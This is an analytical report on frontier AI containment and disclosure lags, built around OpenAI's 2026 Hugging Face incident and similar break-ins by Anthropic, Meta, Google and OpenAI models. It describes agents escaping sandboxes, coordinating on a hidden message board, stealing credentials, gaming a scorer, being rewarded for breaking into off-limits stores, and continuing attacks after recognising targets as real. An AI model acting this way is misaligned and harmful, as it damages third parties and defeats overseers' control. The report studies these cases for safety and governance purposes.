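# Can AI developers contain what they build, and would the world see a major advance coming?

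## The two questions and the terms they need

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability currently available. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. This report asks two questions about these companies. The first is whether they take the danger of their own systems seriously and have the skill and habits to contain those systems and protect them from theft. The second is how much notice rivals, governments and the public would get before a capability jump, which is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large compared with recent progress.

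Whether developers can contain their AI and whether the world would see a major advance coming are connected questions, because nearly all the early evidence about a new model sits inside the company that trained it. A developer that does not notice what its own system is doing cannot warn anyone else. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models given tools and left to carry out a task of many steps by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference that August that the agents had worked together for months before the hack, leaving one another notes on a messaging board that employees did not know about. Even a very strict disclosure law would not have revealed this during those months,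 because nobody at OpenAI knew about it. A company that does understand what its model is doing can also choose not to tell anyone.

Both questions predate the AI companies. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The term now covers any process in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that each advance brings the next one sooner. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, so his paper raised both speed and containment. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast such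 a machine could improve itself in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Yudkowsky thought it could happen very quickly, while Hanson thought progress would be gradual and shared among many groups. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then asked whether a single project might get far enough ahead to dictate terms to everyone else. These writers had to argue mostly from theory and analogy, but since 2026 there have been cases to examine.

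### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides developing an AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice: collecting data, pre-training, post-training, combining the model with other software, deployment, and later monitoring and updates. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer feeds the model an immense number of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. The numbers that record these strengths, called the model weights, make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

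That makes training harder to undo than release. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, explains why in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A company can end the risks of a particular use by withdrawing the model from sale or telling its staff to stop using it, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the company holds the weights without strong security. RAND, an American research institute, grades such security from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states. Outsiders seldom hear about a model while it is still in training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists even the existence of a new pre-training run among the business secrets that disclosure could reveal to competitors.

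In post-training, the developer alternates between testing the model and refining it, partly through reinforcement learning, which gives the model positive feedback for wanted outputs and negative feedback for unwanted ones. Much of this work now involves agents, which act on computers while they are still in training. The developer therefore needs containment, meaning technical barriers that keep a model in training or testing from reaching systems it was not given access to. The developer also sometimes has reason to run a model with fewer safeguards than a customer's version would have. OpenAI did this in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in to see the full extent of the models' hacking ability, as the company explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

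Outsiders can learn of a model at this stage by invitation, or by accident when an agent turns up in their own systems. Invitations have become more common. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI promised them, including source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms that limit what Apollo may publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses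 to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. An internal-only model is one that staff use or test but that the company has not released. Charnock and colleagues prefer to define internal deployment by task, counting any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy it too. Their definition is better for judging what could go wrong inside the company, but internal-only models matter more for judging how much notice outsiders get.

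A company can have a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to Stix and colleagues, and Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff were widely using its Mythos model before the company had finished developing it. The version that staff use may also be more dangerous than the eventual product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read a company's private code or launch training runs.

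News of an internal-only model gets out through a few narrow channels:

- **Company publications.** OpenAI has published a record of its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. The figures come from OpenAI's own code and, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out, outsiders have no way to verify them.
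- **Reports to regulators.** California's law SB 53, for instance, requires quarterly summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are confidential.
- **Government review.** In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US government examine its models before release, under a voluntary executive order that Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, describes. Later that month the administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported.
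- **Staff who talk to the press.** Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. A summary of her article, BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'*, has the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones.

None of these is much like what happens at release. Kwon and Casper observe that once a model is on the market, users report on it, researchers and journalists examine it, and competitors take it apart, whether or not the developer wants them to. Internal use prompts none of this scrutiny, so outsiders depend on what the company decides to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must hand over trial protocols before and during testing.

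### Judging competence

"Competent" is too coarse a word for these cases because a developer can fail in different ways. It can fail to foresee the danger, foresee it but lack the means to contain it, or have the means but fail to act on the signs in time.

Foresight has been fairly good, at least on paper. METR's article named three ways a model could do harm before release: thieves could take it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the company's "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. For models at the "High" level, one step down, the same passage ties the safeguards to deployment. By August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was making the broader point, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical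 capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Judging this part of competence depends heavily on dates, because the 2025 framework is evidence of foresight while the later document mostly reflects hindsight.

The means of containment are the barriers, the monitoring software and the people. According to OpenAI's account of the break-in, its models got around controls intended to isolate them, then compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Someone had foreseen enough to build the controls, but they failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly sets out several layers of defence. Models under research stay in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Internal deployment adds tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend)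 and close monitoring, and external deployment adds protection against misuse by customers.

Acting in time means acting within hours, sometimes minutes. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The signs were therefore in the record, and there was time to act on them. The replay is weaker evidence about the next incident, since OpenAI built the new system knowing how this one had unfolded. A live case from September 2026 is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the open internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing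 the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way.

Security culture is how staff and managers habitually treat risks and warning signs, as distinct from written policy. It determines whether anybody looks at an alert and whether they feel free to stop an expensive training run because of it. Culture is the part outsiders make claims about most easily, even though they find it hardest to observe. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. What people at a company did when they received a particular warning is better evidence of its culture.

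### Surprise to whom?

A capability jump could surprise the developer, its rivals and governments, or the public. Jumps surprise some of these groups but not others more often than one might expect.

A developer can be surprised by its own model because training produces a model whose abilities the developer then has to discover. Stix and colleagues suspect that companies often do this by "dogfooding", using the model for internal work and seeing what happens, so they would tend to discover security flaws only after something had failed. They admit that this is partly speculation, because outsiders can't see what companies do internally. The messaging board that OpenAI's employees did not know about is at least consistent with their suspicion.

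Governments and rivals belong together because both could act on early notice, a government by intervening and a rival by changing its own plans. Their access differs a great deal. US officials were involved in the release of GPT-5.6 before most users had access, but rivals get no such preview. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has complained that it must make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards.

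The public usually learns of an advance last, and may learn little about it. When unnamed employees call a system "far more capable", readers can tell that there has been an advance but not how large it is. Stix and colleagues worry most about the extreme case, in which an intelligence explosion happens inside one company and nobody outside detects it while the company gathers economic and political power. The developer might not be surprised at all in that scenario.

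### Lag and warning

Two differences between dates make the idea of notice more exact.

- **Disclosure lag** is the time between an event or model existing inside a company and outsiders learning of it.
- **Warning time** is the time between outsiders' first credible evidence of a capability and its first effects that cannot be undone.

Suppose a company puts a model into internal use on day 0, a newspaper publishes credible evidence of what it can do on day 60, and the model causes irreversible effects on day 90. The disclosure lag is 60 − 0 = 60 days, and the warning time is 90 − 60 = 30 days. If the newspaper had published on day 20, the lag would have been 20 days and the warning time 70. If it had published on day 100, the warning time would have been −10 days, meaning the public would have learned of the capability from the damage.

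The lag consists of the time the company takes to learn what the model can do and the time it then takes to tell the public. If the company did not understand the model's abilities until day 45, the first part lasted 45 of the 60 days and the second lasted 15. A disclosure law can shorten the second part, but only better testing and monitoring can shorten the first. The dates also differ by audience. If the company briefed a government on day 50, officials had 40 days' warning and everyone else had 30.

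In practice, Day 0 can be hard to determine. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems tend to change continuously, without the numbered versions that customers expect. Outsiders may also learn that a model exists well before they have credible evidence of what it can do, in which case the lag for the model has ended but the warning time has not begun. Disclosure can also change the date of the harm. Defenders who hear early may postpone or prevent it. But Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that a company which reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push its competitors to speed up their own AI research, and some of the days gained by earlier disclosure would then be lost.

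## How OpenAI missed signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is unusually well documented, with two accounts published on 26 August. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers what the company's staff saw and decided as well as what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety research group Redwood Research, covers only the agents.

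The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters (the "flag") as proof. The agents used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, and an internal research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack used the research model. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a shared service that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories.

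OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated from the others, but METR counted roughly 1,200 that found a way to leave messages for one another in the package service. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a companion post to its report, quotes agents that declined to take part and called the activity unethical in their written reasoning.

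### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

The earliest misuse of the package service that OpenAI has found dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote a file to it. On 12 May, during a training run, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents came across such notes and started writing their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had blocked them from accessing.

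According to the technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using the message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. Some employees had therefore known about the message board for more than six weeks when the break-in began, although OpenAI's staff gave the impression at the Black Hat security conference, three weeks before the report, that employees did not know about it. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, also highlighted the admission that OpenAI knew in late May that models under test were getting onto the open internet. The company has not explained which team this was, whom the team told, or whether anyone made any decisions as a result.

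A month later, on 26 June, agents doing ExploitGym tasks gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day a security monitoring tool raised an alert about something probing the research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

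This seems the hardest decision in the record to defend, since the responders had correctly identified most of what would matter two weeks later. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. A charitable guess is that they considered an alert about network probing normal during a hacking test. But each task was to break one particular target by one particular route, and neither a message board nor a stepping stone into OpenAI's own network was part of that. The run continued, and by 29 June the agents could execute their own code on the package service.

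Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the service down. Responders restoring it on 5 July found an account that the agents had created for themselves, along with other changes that only an administrator could have made. This time OpenAI quickly took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service with the known routes blocked. On 6 July it reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The rebuild also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect.

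OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The new barriers initially blocked attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

### From the break-in to the discovery

The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July and lasted until 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI took this as news about a supplier, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

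Two days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity around the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's secrets (stored passwords and keys), including credentials for the monitoring tool. Nobody yet saw a connection with Hugging Face.

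The two companies made the connection on 20 July by combining their evidence. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with its own break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation.

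In its first public announcement, released the next day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate about the alert of 19 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. But a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face caught and stopped that attack, as OpenAI acknowledges a few lines later.

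| Date (2026) | What reached OpenAI | What OpenAI did | Days until the link on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet | The technical report records no response | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert; responders identify the message board | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the package service | OpenAI rebuilds the service and resumes tests on 7 July | 15 |
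| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks about its own data the next day | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert about account activity | Responders stop the runs and investigate | 1 |

The disclosure lag for the break-in itself was ten days, from 11 July to OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible and one more to tell the public, so nearly all of the lag came from slow detection.

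The earlier signs give a different result. The public learned of the May observation and the June alert from the technical report, 92 and 60 days after they happened. Those lags are hard to divide into time when the company did not know and time when it knew and kept quiet, because people in a company learn things at different times. One team knew of the May observation immediately, but the people who would have had to act on it did not.

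The public had no warning time if copying source code counts as an irreversible effect. The agents had copied source code by 13 July, three days before the first public evidence of the attack. Outsiders already had test results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cited in its announcement, showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long hacking operations. Those results did not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack.

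### Why the signs did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI both missed the signs and failed to act on them, but these failures belonged to different people. On-call staff identified the message board on 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed, or that communication between agents mattered, when they handled the outage of 5 July.

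OpenAI says it missed the signs partly because misbehaving agents do not fit neatly under either "security" or "safety", and recognising what they are doing can take people from several specialist teams. On 5 July, for example, the security team competently closed the hole it had found and notified the vendor. But the agents that came back on 7 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet route were available, and rebuilding a server could not undo habits the model had picked up in training. Anyone who had considered the May observation, the June alert and the July outage together would have had a reason to hold back the model as well as repair the server.

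The second failure was trusting shared infrastructure. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet but given them a service that was connected to it. Many workloads logged in with the same credential. METR adds that the software does not separate users' activity and, as far as METR understands, was not designed to. In July, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated", but its August report concludes that no single control deserves that much confidence and that each layer of protection should hold even if the others fail.

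OpenAI had also switched off safeguards so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. That justified disabling the filters that would make a model refuse, but it didn't justify leaving the tests unmonitored. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. A monitor that only reads and raises alarms would not have affected the results unless someone decided to stop the run.

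The missing instructions may have mattered more than the missing filters. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. Giving the model the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they were done with the benefit of hindsight, as was its replay of the incident through the new monitoring system.

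The last failure goes back to training. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that its reward system had sometimes rewarded exactly this kind of conduct. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. During a training run that fed into the research model, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment increasingly often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but serious forms, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply.

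ExploitGym then gave agents with these tendencies tasks they could not solve. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (about 22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR reports an estimate from the test's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to find the board and join in.

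The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were looking for solutions online. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. It also found that within hours of setting up the board, they had a way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a correct flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed, so the attack gained them nothing. This makes such behaviour harder to predict, because a risk assessment that asked what an agent stood to gain from attacking Hugging Face would have found nothing.

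### OpenAI's defence

Several facts count in OpenAI's favour. It had tested its sandbox before using it, and the agents got past it through flaws that the software's maker did not know about. OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation, so its on-call staff had no precedent. It named itself as the source within a day of finding out. It then published a long report that includes the May observation and the June decision, although both could hurt its reputation and outsiders could not easily have discovered either.

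OpenAI's technical report also concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the companion post, published the same day, says they "should have". "Should have" is more accurate, because OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June without foreseeing an unknown flaw or a new kind of attack. The agents had left their assigned task and begun communicating in secret, which was reason enough to stop the run and investigate.

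Under OpenAI's new rules, staff paged about the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the default was to continue the test unless somebody made the case for stopping it. OpenAI now also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. The company promises to decide in advance which teams must respond to an incident, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. It has moved risky workloads onto more strongly isolated machines with little or no internet access, and it paused some of its training while it did this work.

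In August OpenAI was still developing parts of the plan: the tools to shut down a whole class of tests at once, and the scale for deciding which behaviour triggers which response. The aftermath of the incident shows why the shutdown tools matter. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was off. On 28 July the company told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

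OpenAI disclosed some of this under pressure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure in the first week, including a press event on 23 July at which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident because the company was still investigating. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for others to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. OpenAI had by then promised a technical report, which appeared five weeks after the first announcement. That does not seem slow for an investigation of this size.

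Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI's report gives almost none of the models' reasoning in their own words and none of the employees' reasoning at all. The companion post partly answers the first objection by quoting the agents at length, but the employees' reasoning is still missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had also left out the prompt it gave the agents. METR, which saw the instructions, reports that OpenAI told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

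The employees' reasoning is the most useful thing OpenAI could still release for judging its security culture. The published record doesn't show whether the on-call staff thought the activity was harmless or thought nobody would thank them for stopping the run, and those explanations would imply quite different cultures. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind.

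### The outside inquiry and its terms

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days at the end of July, but invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in their data. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July.

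The terms were still narrow. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned to fix the problems. The agents' takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July was also out of scope. METR was free to describe the terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it capped verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning at thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except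 where noted in the text.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its three investigators had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that this was uncomfortable. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had been deliberately misleading. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment. The investigators had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had also locked away from its own researchers.

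Critics objected to these terms when the study came out. Some thought the team was far too small and the period far too short, given that the agents had been misbehaving since May and went on to take over parts of OpenAI's network. Others objected to the word "independent", because OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed the questions and held a veto over the text. METR's access to the next incident would also depend on OpenAI's goodwill. These critics wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of air-crash investigators. Several critics took care to praise the investigators and blame OpenAI.

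METR responds that the alternative may be no outside inquiry. It says its work depends on good relations with the developers, and that it did not want to give them a reason to keep outsiders away from the next serious incident. It acknowledges that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by its substantive conclusions. It told Fortune that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent".

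The argument is reasonable as long as access is voluntary, and METR used the access well. Its findings on motive differ from the simpler story in OpenAI's report, which suggests that METR was not just repeating what it had heard. But given the concession about judgement calls, a reader can trust METR on what the agents did and still wonder what it would have emphasised differently if it had not needed to be invited back.

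The limits on scope matter more than the limits on wording for judging OpenAI's competence. The alert of 27 June falls within the dates that OpenAI set, but the seven questions don't cover the decisions to let the run continue and to resume testing on 7 July. The public has only OpenAI's account of those decisions and of whatever happened after the observation in May. Lawyers may learn more. According to Axios, in the week of the two reports, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

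## Other break-ins by AI agents and how late they were disclosed

Other developers' AI agents also carried out break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. These developers had run similar tests and kept records of them. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day it had found three break-ins that nobody had noticed. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases, and OpenAI found more of its own, including one on an Australian government website.

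### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each of the three incidents, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a flag, much as in the ExploitGym tests at OpenAI. Irregular, a small firm that tests unreleased models for several developers, supplied the environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

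Claude Opus 4.7 did the most harm. The fictional company in its exercise shared its name with a real website, and in four separate runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. It then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

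The third model, an unreleased model Anthropic used for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Anthropic is encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but cautions against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected the attacks.

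Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review, in a set that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems during one of Irregular's tests. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. This is fairly reassuring about serious cases, but Claude was checking Claude's conduct, and Anthropic's first search had also relied on an AI agent.

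METR's inquiry into these cases has broader terms than its inquiry at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with METR. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but that was a separate study of the speed of Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

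### Meta and Google

Meta acknowledged on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann (2026) first reported the incident in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026). The model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the company's internal systems, according to Mann. Meta had learned of the break-in from Irregular, which had run the test. It promised a full report once it had the facts, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. OpenAI also disclosed in early August that its models had reached the internet in one of Irregular's tests.

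Google said nothing in public until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. In one case, Irregular had again given a fictional company the name of a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to get in. In the other two, it found login details in public online repositories, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In a statement quoted in TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew. Google says the companies suffered no harm.

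Google argued that it had no need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended, with Gemini stopping by itself each time before going further. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts this with Claude, which it describes as carrying on. Opus 4.7 did carry on, but Anthropic's research model also stopped. Google's argument is weak because Gemini stopped only after it had entered strangers' systems, and the barrier that should have kept it off the internet was missing.

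### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, which was unrelated to hacking tests or Irregular, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research spending on medicine. The agent was running without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, and the agent found a way round the refusals.

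The OpenAI agent read parts of the Medicare portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage did. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts in order. OpenAI told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later, confirmed the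 flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government server that the agency did not know about, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

The government was also slow. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September.

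OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it is better to inform people early with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

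### How long outsiders waited

Some dates are known only to the month, so several of the lags below are ranges. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, after Anthropic alerted it on 27 July. The warning therefore probably went out between then and the end of the month. May is only a likely date for Meta's incident, because *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) puts all the Irregular incidents in May, which can't be right for Anthropic's.

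| Case (2026) | Break-in | Developer knew | Public knew | Days from break-in to public | Days after developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, one third party | January | August | 9 September | 221–251 | 9–39 |
| Three Claude models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest | 6 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, one company | Perhaps May | Late July | 5 August | 66–96 if in May | 5–9 |
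| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | By late July | 18 September | 110–140 | At least 49 |
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 | At least 43 |

All of these lags are much longer than the ten days for the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim noticed the attack and went public. In the other cases, the public found out only after the developer noticed, which took months. For the three Claude cases published in July, Anthropic didn't know about the break-ins for almost all of the lag, so a law requiring immediate disclosure would have shortened it by six days at most.

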